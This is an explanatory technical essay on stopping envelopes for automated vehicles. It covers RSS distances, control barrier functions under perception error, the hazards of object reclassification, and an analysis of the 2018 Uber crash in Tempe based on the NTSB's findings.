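The tyres can exert a braking force of at most μ·N, where μ is now the coefficient of friction and N is the force pressing the car onto the road. With μ = 0.7, a car can brake at 6.9 m/s² on a level road but only 5.9 m/s² on a 10 per cent downhill slope, which is just below the 6 m/s² that the follower in the RSS example commits to. Nearly all of the loss comes from gravity pulling the car downhill, because N hardly changes. On ice with μ = 0.1, the car cannot slow down at all on the same slope.

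Cornering also uses tyre grip. A car rounding a curve with an 80-metre radius at 20 m/s needs 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. With μ = 0.7 on a flat road, that leaves at most 4.7 m/s² for braking.

An engineer could allow for all this if the values were known, but Koopman and colleagues list reasons why they are not. The leader may have better brakes or tyres than its manufacturer fitted, and μ can exceed 1 for some materials, so nobody can prove a limit on the leader's braking without restricting which tyres people may buy. The follower's own brakes may be hot, worn or wet from a puddle. A weather service can report the average condition of a road, but a hard stop depends on the patches of road under the tyres. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared track while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

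Conditions can also change after braking has begun. In one example, a car follows another into a valley on dry road and hits ice halfway down. Although it had left a large gap, it slides to the bottom and collides with the lead car, which has slid up the far side and back down. Koopman and colleagues also mention cargo spills, which can remove a road's grip without warning.

Koopman and colleagues also found the gap in the RSS formula that Sidorenko and colleagues later examined, where a follower with stronger brakes hits the leader before either has stopped. Their amended equation takes the larger of the original RSS distance and the distance the follower gains on the leader until their speeds match. Sidorenko and colleagues use the same expression for the distance gained, but also check that the leader has not stopped before the speeds match. Koopman and colleagues omit this check and apply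 the expression whenever the follower brakes harder and is the faster car at the end of the response time. If the leader has already stopped, the equation in effect lets it brake past zero and drive backwards, which makes the required distance too long. This is why the earlier example gave 38.2 metres when 32.2 were enough. The error can only make the car more cautious than necessary.

### A separate proof for each kind of road

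One remedy would be to use the worst value of every parameter, but this requires gaps that drivers will not tolerate in good weather. Koopman and colleagues calculate the gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. If the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the leader at no more than 1 g, the gap has to be 40.5 metres. If the follower may be on ice and manages only 0.05 g, the gap has to be 695 metres, or 727 metres if there is also no limit on the leader's braking.

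Koopman and colleagues reject the remedy of putting probability distributions into the RSS equations because the result would no longer be a proof. They also reject a "worst case" that holds only most of the time because it merely hides the uncertainty.

One proposal is to divide the vehicle's operational design domain, the range of conditions for which it was designed, into many narrow "micro-ODDs". One might cover driving at a steady speed on a dry, level motorway, and another might cover steep, icy roads. Each has fixed limits on friction, slope and braking, so engineers can prove a safe distance for it and test the worst case on a track. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right micro-ODD.

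The car determines which conditions it is in from its sensor measurements and from what is likely in the situation. Near freezing, it should switch to an icy-road setting before a bridge, even if no sensor has detected ice. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should prepare for a child to follow. It may also need to brake lightly now and then to check that its brakes still work as assumed. If none of the defined conditions applies, it falls back on a defensive behaviour, usually stopping. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could begin with a car that stays below 20 km/h in many situations and add faster settings as engineers validate them.

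The proposal is useful mainly because it exposes a weak point, which is that the proofs depend on the selection being right. The paper leaves the mathematics of the selection to future work. Switching is also a problem. If a car is following at 40.5 metres on dry road and then hits ice, the distance it needs suddenly becomes 695 metres. Switching early avoids this only where the car can foresee the change.

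### Absorbing a measurement error

Measurement errors are easier to handle if they can be bounded. Dean and colleagues consider a machine that measures its state only indirectly, through a complicated measurement y such as a camera image. A trained model turns y into an estimate x̂ of the true state x. The engineer knows only that the size of the estimation error is at most ε(y).

A standard filter would insert x̂ into the CBF condition as if it were the truth. The measurement-robust CBF subtracts a margin first:

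L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − (a(y) + b(y)·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be upper limits on how fast L_f h, α(h) and L_g h can change with the state. The terms a and b in the margin are then a(y) = ε(y)·(K₁ + K₂) and b(y) = ε(y)·K₃ (a here is not a braking rate). The true state is within ε(y) of the estimate, so the true condition can be worse than the estimated one by at most this margin. If the inequality holds with the margin, the ordinary CBF condition holds at the true state, and the invariance proof applies.

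In the braking example, the car drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It measures its speed exactly, but its measured gap of 15 metres may be wrong by up to 2 metres. Only α(h) depends on the gap, so with γ = 1 the margin a is 2 and b is zero. The limit on the command falls from −2.5 to −3.5 m/s², as if the obstacle were 2 metres closer. If the speed may be wrong too, the filter can no longer compute exactly how much each unit of braking changes h. The resulting error grows with the strength of the command, which is why b multiplies ‖u‖.

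The added term turns the optimisation from a quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which a computer can still solve efficiently. The program may have no solution if the error bound is too large. Dean and colleagues show that the method works if, at every safe state, either the command affects h strongly enough to outweigh the error or the machine stays safe without any command. From this condition, developers can work out how much error the perception model may have and where to collect more training images. The condition is hard to meet with machine learning because the proof needs an error bound at every state, while developers usually measure average error.

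The researchers tested both filters on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine that had to keep its tilt within limits. When they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured angle, the standard filter let the machine leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. They then trained a model on 800 simulated camera images to estimate the Segway's position and tilt, and again only the robust filter kept it safe. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the bound was not quite correct even in this small test. The researchers had also estimated the rates K₁ to K₃ from a grid of sample states, without proving them.

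The practical version of the filter adds a slack variable, which lets the solver violate the condition, with a large penalty, when it finds no other solution. This avoids solver failure but weakens the guarantee. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reports a later test on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

### When the input is unfamiliar

An error bound measured on familiar images may fail on unfamiliar ones. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) replaces the fixed bound with one that grows when the perception network is uncertain. Before the machine runs, the method records the largest ratio of the network's error to its uncertainty score on data like its training data. While the machine is running, the method multiplies that ratio by the current score and uses the result as the error bound ε.

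The experiment compared two kinds of score. A deep ensemble trains five networks and measures how much their predictions differ. SCOD uses a single network and measures how far a new input departs from the patterns in its training data. A perception network was trained to locate small round obstacles from the lidar scans of a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars.

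| Filter, with unfamiliar obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Each row covers 1,000 runs. In a second simulation, a four-legged robot trained on a ball in clear view faced a cube in conditions resembling dense fog. The robot collided with the cube in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. The ordinary controller was set to steer the robot at the cube, so a robot that never approached it would also have had no collisions.

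The impressive collision figures don't come from a correct error bound. With SCOD, the interval around the estimated distance contained the true distance in only 20.6 per cent of time steps. The deep ensemble's interval contained it in 70.3 per cent, but the car got stuck in two runs out of three. The result also depends on which calibration data the engineer discards. When Yun and Azizan kept the outliers in the SCOD version, the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1 to 28.3 per cent. They claim only empirical assurance, since the usual statistical guarantee requires new data to resemble the calibration data. The tests also used one stationary obstacle at a time and gave the filter its radius, which a car would have to estimate for a truly unfamiliar object.

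Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, use a probabilistic approach, which Koopman and colleagues avoid. They limit the probability that the car applies a smaller envelope than it would need if it could observe everything perfectly. Suppose perception gives a 97 per cent probability that the vehicle ahead is driving at 20 m/s and a 3 per cent probability that it is driving at 10 m/s. The corresponding RSS distances are 22.0 and 40.8 metres. If the car may accept a 5 per cent risk, 22.0 metres is enough, but if it may accept only 1 per cent, it has to keep 40.8 metres.

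Bernhard and colleagues tested the method in simulated motorway merging and found that an engineer can trade safety against performance by choosing the risk level. For a regulator, a stated risk is more informative than a hand-picked worst case. But if the perception system is overconfident, the real risk is higher than the stated one.

### Why a position bound does not cover a wrong class

A measurement-robust CBF treats measurement error as a distance between the measured and true states. Its proof works because a small error in position or speed changes the safety condition only a little. This reasoning does not extend to an object's class, which can determine which function h the filter uses, what motion it predicts for the object, or whether there is a constraint at all.

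RSS requires a car on a residential street to be ready for a standing pedestrian to set off in any direction, but it treats a litter bin as stationary. If perception locates the pedestrian to the millimetre but classifies them as a litter bin, the position error is practically zero, and so is the robust margin. The filter then correctly enforces the constraint for a stationary object, which does not allow for the pedestrian moving.

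If an engineer adds an object's class to the state as a number, say 0 for a litter bin and 1 for a person, the error in that number is either 0 or 1. A bound that covers misclassification therefore has to be 1 all the time, and the car would have to treat every litter bin as a person.

A network can be wrong even when its uncertainty score is low, and then the score doesn't help. When the score is high, ATOM-CBF widens the margin but doesn't change the object's predicted motion. If the person mistaken for a litter bin starts moving towards the car's path at 1.6 m/s, they cover an extra metre of margin in about 0.6 seconds.

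## How can a reclassification put a machine outside its envelope?

A car that treated every object as a person would have to creep past every bollard and parked van. Class-dependent constraints let a car keep a larger margin around people than around things. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) criticises ordinary CBFs for "semantic blindness", because they behave the same way around every obstacle. The paper's filter for legged robots varies the margin with the context. It also keeps tracking objects that have left the camera's view, so the robot does not lose their labels.

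*Risk-Aware Safety Filters with Poisson Safety Functions and Laplace Guidance Fields* (2025) gives a wall priority 1, a chair 3 and a human 6, and converts each priority r into a risk weight, 1 − e^(−αr). With an illustrative α of 0.5, the weights are 0.39, 0.78 and 0.95. If the software mistakes a seated person for a chair, the weight drops from 0.95 to 0.78 and the robot passes closer to the person.

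### Where the class enters a constraint

An object's class can set the numbers in a constraint, select the model of how the object moves, or decide whether there is a constraint at all. One short function does all of this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that includes Intel's RSS library. The function is in CARLA's *RssCheck.cpp* and chooses the RSS settings for each object near the car. These are its default assumptions about the other party:

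| Assumption | Vehicle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration during the response time | 3.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Least braking afterwards | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Type of calculation | Along and across the lane | In two dimensions, without lanes |

The change in values alone can make a large difference to the calculated stopping distance. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the car at 5 m/s. With the pedestrian values, the cyclist covers 2.75 metres in the response time, reaches 6 m/s and needs another 9 metres to stop, for a total of 11.75 metres. With the vehicle values, the same cyclist covers 17 metres in the response time, reaches 12 m/s and needs another 18 metres to stop, for a total of 35 metres. The library has a separate type for bicycles, but CARLA's default function doesn't give them their own values.

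Intel's *Parameter Discussion* shows one way to limit this dependence. Braking and acceleration differ between types of vehicle, but software cannot reliably identify the specific car, so the library uses the same constants for all vehicles. It also treats every other vehicle as human-driven, because it may be impossible to tell. Reclassifying a sports car as a van therefore does not change these constants. The drawback is a longer gap behind vehicles with weak brakes. The integrator can still override this choice, because Intel allows a separate set of values for each object in the calculation.

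The choice of motion model matters more. Intel describes two models for places without lanes. In one, a vehicle can change its rate of turn only by a limited amount during the response time, and then continues on a circle. In the other, a pedestrian can turn on a small circle during the response time, and then continues in a straight line. In CARLA's default settings, a vehicle's tightest circle has a radius of 3.5 metres, so a parked vehicle would have to drive nearly four metres to end up two metres to the side, while a standing pedestrian, who may set off in any direction, would have to walk only two.

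A motion model also needs a speed, which it gets from the object's tracking history. Some software discards that history when the object's class changes, on the assumption that a car's past path is a poor guide to a pedestrian's motion. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did this. After discarding the history, the tracker must estimate the speed from new measurements alone. If each measured position can be off by 20 centimetres, a speed calculated from two measurements a tenth of a second apart can be wrong by 4 m/s. With measurements a full second apart, the error is at most 0.4 m/s.

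Until then, the filter may treat a walking person as standing. With the RSS pedestrian values, a person walking at 2 m/s could travel another 3.5 metres before stopping, while a standing person could travel only half a metre. If the person is two metres from the car's path and walking towards it, treating them as standing removes the constraint, even though the new class, pedestrian, is correct.

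*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulated encounters with a pedestrian on an urban road. Errors in the pedestrian's perceived position barely affected safety. But in one version of the scenario, safety fell as the simulated perception lost track of the pedestrian more often. When the probability of losing track approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict the path, and the car did not brake.

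An object's class can also remove it from the calculation. Intel's *ad::rss::world Namespace Reference* states that the library always considers an object marked "not relevant" safe. Intel intends the mark for objects that cannot get in the car's way, such as an oncoming car that has already gone past, but CARLA's default function applies it to anything not classed as a vehicle or pedestrian.

A CBF filter can have the same gap. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a three-dimensional map from an ordinary video camera and labels its surfaces. The software then enlarges each obstacle by a margin that depends on its label, and it can leave out anything whose label is not on a list of relevant obstacles. Finally, it calculates the distance to the nearest remaining obstacle. If an object has been left out, the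 CBF limits the robot's commands as if the space it occupies were empty.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) separates errors about an object's state (a speed estimate that is too low), its existence (a road user that the car fails to detect) and its class (a pedestrian classified as a cyclist). When constraints depend on class, a class error can have the effects of the other two, because it can set a speed to zero or make a detected object vanish from the filter. Standard tests in CARLA will not show these effects because the simulator gives the RSS component the true state of other road users, according to CARLA's *RSS* page.

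### One safe set for each class

If the constraint depends on the class, so does the safe set. Let h_k be the barrier function for an object of class k. The safe set for that class is

C_k = all states x with h_k(x) ≥ 0

The CBF theorem applies to one set C_k at a time, so it guarantees that the machine stays in that set only while the class is k.

Suppose the class changes from k to m at time T. The theorem guarantees that the state x(T) is in C_k, but its guarantee continues after T only if x(T) is also in C_m, which nothing so far has ensured. The safety margin jumps from h_k(x(T)) to h_m(x(T)), even though the state itself does not change at that instant. The CBF condition cannot prevent this jump because it only limits how fast one function h may fall as the machine moves.

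For example, a robot stands 0.5 metres from an object it has classified as a box, with a required margin of 0.2 metres. Its h is +0.3 metres. If the label changes to "person" and the margin to 0.8 metres, h becomes −0.3 metres even though the robot hasn't moved. The car that drove from dry onto wet road in the barrier-certificate example had the same problem, but in that case the road really had changed.

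Some changes of class cannot put the machine outside its envelope. If the old set C_k lies inside the new set C_m, as when a person is reclassified as a box, the state is already in the new set. Changing the coefficient γ also preserves the guarantee, because it does not move the edge of the set. Zhang and colleagues vary both the margin and γ with the class. A new γ can make the command jump, but only a larger margin can put the robot outside its safe set.

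Control engineers know how to switch safely between safe sets when they can choose the moment. *Provably Safe Control of Lagrangian Systems in Obstacle-Scattered Environments* (2020) describes a controller that guides a robot through a chain of overlapping safe regions, along a path designed to pass through the overlaps. The controller switches to the next region's constraint only while the robot's position and speed satisfy both constraints. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also requires both barrier functions to be zero or positive at the switch, and a suitable command to exist within the machine's limits. Its controller switches when the current constraint leaves it too few commands to choose from.

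The perception system reclassifies an object when an image is clear enough or enough frames agree, regardless of the machine's state. If the machine is approaching the object, the change is likely to come at a bad time, because the view improves as the distance shrinks, and a shorter distance leaves less room to meet a stricter constraint.

### A fixed object becomes a pedestrian

A car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h). To stop, it would hold its speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s². An object stands 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side of the strip of road the car will drive over. Perception classifies the object as fixed. A fixed object beside the strip will never be in the way, so it imposes no limit, and the car carries on.

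The class then changes to pedestrian. The constraint for pedestrians assumes that one may walk into the path at 2 m/s at any moment, which is stricter than the RSS assumption for someone standing still. Now the car must be able to stop before it reaches that point. It needs

15·0.5 + 15²/(2·6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

and it has 25. If the pedestrian sets off at once, they are in the path after one second. The car brakes as designed and hits them at 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) about 2.4 seconds after the reclassification, so the pedestrian could even have waited for more than a second first.

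The car passed the 26.25-metre mark less than a tenth of a second before the class changed. Even this short delay greatly raises the arrival speed, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If a car braking with deceleration a is short of room by a distance s, it arrives at a speed of √(2·a·s). A shortfall of 10 centimetres gives an arrival speed of 1.1 m/s, and a shortfall of 1.25 metres gives 3.9 m/s.

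Perception software often waits for several frames to agree before it changes a label, since a single frame can be wrong. If this takes 0.3 seconds, the car covers another 4.5 metres at full speed and the impact speed rises to 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). The wait can be much longer in the system by Zhang and colleagues, where each frame adds to a vote weight if it agrees with the stored label and subtracts from it if it disagrees. The label changes only when the weight falls below zero, so a wrong label takes longer to correct the longer an object has had it. If 20 equally confident frames have built up the weight for a wrong label, replacing it takes 21 frames, or about one to two seconds at the system's 10 to 20 updates a second.

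The reclassification is dangerous only within a certain band of distances. At 26.25 metres or more, the car can still stop. Very close to the object, it can get past first. The pedestrian needs one second to cover the 2 metres to the path, and a car that holds its speed covers 15 metres in that second. If the object is less than 15 metres away, the front of the car has gone by before the pedestrian arrives. Counting only frontal impacts, the dangerous band therefore runs from 15 to 26.25 metres. (The pedestrian could still walk into the side of the car, and just below 15 metres the car escapes only if it does not brake.)

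The table gives the impact speed if the car brakes and the pedestrian is standing in the path when it arrives.

| Distance when the class changes | Without a confirmation delay | With 0.3 s to confirm the class |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | No impact | 3.0 m/s |
| 25 m | 3.9 m/s | 8.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 8.7 m/s | 11.4 m/s |
| 15 m | 11.6 m/s | 13.7 m/s |

Without the confirmation delay, a car travelling at 15 m/s would cross the band in three quarters of a second. The delay moves the far edge out to 30.75 metres, so the car spends just over a second in the band.

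For other speeds, if the pedestrian needs time t to reach the path, the band runs from v·t to v·ρ + v²/(2a). It exists only if t is less than ρ + v/(2a). With the one second of this example, that requires a speed above 6 m/s (22 km/h). A slower car can always either stop or get past. At 15 m/s, the band exists for any object from which a pedestrian could reach the path within 1.75 seconds. For a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s, that means any object up to 3.5 metres to the side, a range that includes most of the pavement and every parked car on an ordinary street.

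### A moving car becomes a fixed object

A reclassification can also put a machine outside its envelope by changing the speed assigned to another object. In the RSS example, the car follows another at 20 m/s and needs a gap of 22.0 metres. If it is 30 metres behind, it has 8 metres to spare. Suppose perception relabels the car ahead as a fixed obstruction, so the filter sets its speed to zero. The calculation then no longer allows for the leader's braking distance, so the required gap rises to 47.0 metres and the car is 17 metres short.

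To stop within 30 metres, the car would have to brake at 10 m/s² after the response time if it held its speed during that time, or at 11.2 m/s² if it accelerated, as RSS permits. Both values are far above the 6 m/s² that the car commits to. They also exceed the 8 m/s² that a driver behind may assume as the car's hardest braking, so a car with brakes strong enough to stop in time would violate its duty to that driver by doing so.

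None of this braking is necessary, because the car ahead is still driving at 20 m/s. Any car following at between 22.0 and 47.0 metres is safe under one label and unsafe under the other. At 20 m/s, these distances are gaps of 1.1 to 2.35 seconds, which are common in ordinary traffic.

### When the filter has no solution

A CBF filter has to turn the negative margin into a command. In the pedestrian example, the brakes take effect half a second after the class changes, when the car is 17.5 metres from the crossing point. It needs 18.75 metres to stop, so its spare distance h is −1.25 metres. The limit for a braking car, derived earlier, is u ≤ −a + a·γ·h/v. With γ = 1 per second, this gives

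u ≤ −6 + 6·1·(−1.25)/15 = −6.5 m/s²

Because h is negative, this is more than the 6 m/s² the designer based the barrier on. With γ = 5, the limit is −8.5 m/s². If confirming the class takes another 0.3 seconds, h falls to −5.75 metres before braking begins, and the limits become −8.3 m/s² for γ = 1 and −17.5 m/s² for γ = 5.

If the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², no command meets any of these limits and the quadratic program has no solution. The designer may have kept some braking capacity in reserve. *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) defines a CBF on a region D that contains the safe set and may extend beyond it, and a suitable command still exists in the part of D outside the safe set. If the barrier assumes 6 m/s² but the brakes can reach 8, then at 15 m/s and with γ = 1, D extends 5 metres beyond the edge of the safe set. This is enough for the prompt reclassification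 but not for the delayed one. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use covers only states inside the safe set, so it does not guarantee a suitable command after a jump out of it.

Even brakes that could follow the limit exactly would not prevent the collision. With γ = 1, h would rise from −1.25 metres towards zero without reaching it. The gap is zero at the crossing point, so a negative h there means that the car is still moving, at about 1.3 m/s. It could therefore hit a pedestrian there while still returning to the safe set.

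A reclassification never leaves RSS without a permitted command, because its proper response is to brake at the committed rate or harder. But the proof of the RSS theorem no longer holds, because its induction assumes that the response begins when the situation first becomes dangerous. The library also decides who has to brake partly by looking back to the last safe moment. For an object just reclassified as a pedestrian, that moment was judged safe under the rules for another class. The result resembles a reckless cut-in, where another driver suddenly takes away the required gap, except that no other road user has done anything wrong.

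### Corrections and errors

The filter receives the same signal, a stricter class, whether perception corrects a mistake or makes one. If the object 25 metres ahead really is a pedestrian, the car was already too close before the reclassification, and it had no valid guarantee while it classified the person as a fixed object. Its records would still show the constraint as satisfied until the change, so a developer who looked only at h would wrongly conclude that the car had been safe until then.

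If the object is in fact a post, the car was safe all along and the reclassification makes it brake unnecessarily. Full braking for 0.3 seconds slows it by 1.8 m/s, which is unpleasant for passengers and can surprise the driver behind, though under RSS that driver would be at fault for a collision. At this distance, waiting 0.3 seconds to check the new label avoids some needless braking, but it multiplies the energy of an impact with a real pedestrian by 4.6. A designer choosing the waiting time therefore has to consider the car's distance from the object as well as the number of label errors.

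In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki calls a misperception irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in the true situation and the perceived one. At 100 metres, a car at 15 m/s may hold its speed or accelerate moderately whether the object is a post or a pedestrian. At 25 metres, holding speed is safe if the object is a post, but if it is a pedestrian who may step out, no braking command within the design limit is safe. An accuracy figure averaged over all distances combines these cases.

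The effect on a stopping envelope also depends on which classes are confused. Confusing two kinds of lorry matters little, but confusing a fixed object with something that can walk may remove the envelope altogether. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derives the classes a car needs from traffic law, safety and perception. Safety adds only six categories, because traffic law already captures many of the differences between vulnerable road users and other traffic. The six include whether hitting an obstacle is likely to injure someone and whether an object may move erratically, as animals do.

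Errors towards a less strict class are the hardest to notice. If perception relabels a pedestrian as a post, h jumps upwards, the filter lifts its limit and the planner may accelerate. The filter doesn't brake and no solver fails, so a developer who counts interventions will see an improvement. If the label changes back a second later, a car at 15 m/s is at least 15 metres closer, and a pedestrian who was safely 40 metres away is now inside the dangerous band.

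## What have crashes and attacks shown about changed classifications?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's own automated driving system, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her. During that time, the software repeatedly changed its classification of her but never classified her as a pedestrian.

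The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows in detail how a perception system can fail to give a planner, and any filter that uses the same object list, the one fact that would have made the car brake. The report does not say that the car used a formal stopping envelope, so the crash doesn't show an envelope's guarantee failing.

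### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the speed limit, in the right-hand of two through lanes. The woman came from the median on its left, where there was no crossing.

Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it. This assumption was the object's "goal", which the software combined with the object's tracking history to predict a path. "Other" objects had no goal, and the software treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The table condenses the NTSB's timeline.

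| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
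| 1.5 s | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software first lost information about the woman before any lidar label had changed. At 5.6 seconds, the radar had estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer round her on the right, which was the direction she was walking in. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software recognised an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator in the driver's seat took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph (17.4 m/s), and braked 0.7 seconds after it. (The car had lost some speed by then,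 mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.)

### When could the car still have stopped?

The following is arithmetic on the NTSB's figures, not a finding of the NTSB. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited jerk, the rate at which the deceleration builds up, to 5 m/s³. The brakes therefore needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. In those 1.4 seconds, a car that starts at 20 m/s loses

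½·5·1.4² = 4.9 m/s

and covers

20·1.4 − 5·1.4³/6 = 25.7 metres

The car is then travelling at 15.1 m/s and needs another 15.1²/(2·7) = 16.3 metres to stop, for a total of 42.0 metres. The jerk limit accounts for more than 13 of those metres. A car at 20 m/s covers 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the last chance to stop within the system's limits came roughly two seconds before the impact. Any delay in the computer or the brakes would make it earlier.

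The next table repeats the calculation under two other braking assumptions. The first uses the jerk limit that Uber adopted after the crash. The second assumes that the car instantly brakes at 0.92 g, the deceleration that the Tempe police estimated it could reach on that road.

| Braking from 20 m/s | Stopping distance | Last moment to begin | What the software predicted then |
|---|---|---|---|
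| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 42.0 m | 2.1 s | A bicycle in the left lane |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 32.0 m | 1.6 s | A bicycle in the left lane |
| 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) at once | 22.2 m | 1.1 s | A bicycle in the car's own lane |

The times assume a steady 20 m/s. The real car was a little slower towards the end, which changes the times by about a tenth of a second. They are also slightly strict, because a car that slows without stopping arrives later, when the pedestrian may already have walked clear.

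At 2.1 seconds, the car was at the edge of the envelope for a person walking across. Its software had been detecting the woman for three and a half seconds, but it classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. The constraint for such a bicycle requires no braking.

### What the changes of class contributed

At the first detection, the woman was about 3 metres from the median kerb. Judging by the lane widths, the impact was roughly 12 metres from the kerb, so she walked at about 1.6 m/s. Between the first lidar detection and the change to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, she moved about 4 metres across the road, roughly the width of a lane.

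The software could have detected this movement if it had kept her successive positions together. Even with the 20-centimetre measurement error from the earlier example, two positions measured a second apart would have given her sideways speed to within 0.4 m/s. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the lidar had been detecting her for a second, and the car was about 80 metres away, nearly twice its stopping distance. But at that moment the software changed her classification and restarted its prediction as if she were stationary.

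The discarded history only partly explains the wrong prediction. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the class stayed "bicycle", so the software was building up a history again. Although the woman walked another metre and a half towards the car's lane in that second, the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it had assigned based on the class than to the movement the sensors had measured.

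It is also doubtful that the correct class alone would have been enough. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, the software gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. It could predict their path from their observed speed only if it had classified them as pedestrians continuously. Switching to "pedestrian" at 2.5 seconds would have cleared that history, as every other switch did.

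The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Arizona law requires such people to yield to vehicles, and the NTSB concluded that the woman had broken it. But a law about who must yield is a poor predictor of what people do. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving, and the company's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber had still not changed the design to allow for jaywalkers, although its operator training included them.

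When the system predicted that the woman would stay still, it counted her as an obstacle only if she was directly in the car's path. She reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, but at 20 m/s the car needed 2.1 seconds of warning to stop. At that speed and with these brakes, a system that waits until a walking person is in its lane will brake too late even if it detects the person perfectly. With 1.5 seconds of warning, the same brakes could have stopped a car travelling at up to about 12 m/s (27 mph).

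### What the braking design and the operator contributed

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take more than the permitted deceleration of 7 m/s² or jerk of 5 m/s³. The one-second suppression therefore began only when permitted braking was already too weak. After that second, the software checked again whether permitted braking would prevent the collision. Unless the hazard had moved away or had never existed, permitted braking was bound to be even less adequate than before. If it could not prevent the collision, the system slowed the car gradually and alerted the operator. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

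When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked at once within its own limits, it would, by calculation, have hit the woman at about 15.5 m/s instead of 17.4, because the braking force would still have been building up. With the later jerk limit of 20 m/s³, it would have hit her at about 10 m/s, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact. If it had braked immediately at the limit of the tyres' grip, it might just have stopped in time.

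So the faults in perception used up the time for a controlled stop, and the braking design then wasted what was left. The two faults may also be related. Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for a hazard that did not exist. Software that reclassifies an object several times in a second is likely to produce such alarms. If a developer responds by delaying the brakes, the stopping envelope has to include that delay in the response time.

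Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was looking down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact, while her phone streamed a television programme. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34 per cent of the time. The system did not alert her when the suppression began, so the first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act.

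An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. After the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly towards the site at night could see a person in dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 0.92 g needs 52 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the operator needed to notice the woman 2.6 seconds before the impact. The line of sight was clear for at least the last 5.6 seconds. The NTSB therefore named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one a few months before the crash.

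The NTSB ranked the causes to answer how the crash could have been prevented. For designing safety constraints, the more useful finding is that every other layer of protection was missing. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, with separate sensors and its own pedestrian recognition, but Uber's system switched off that braking while driving the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands.

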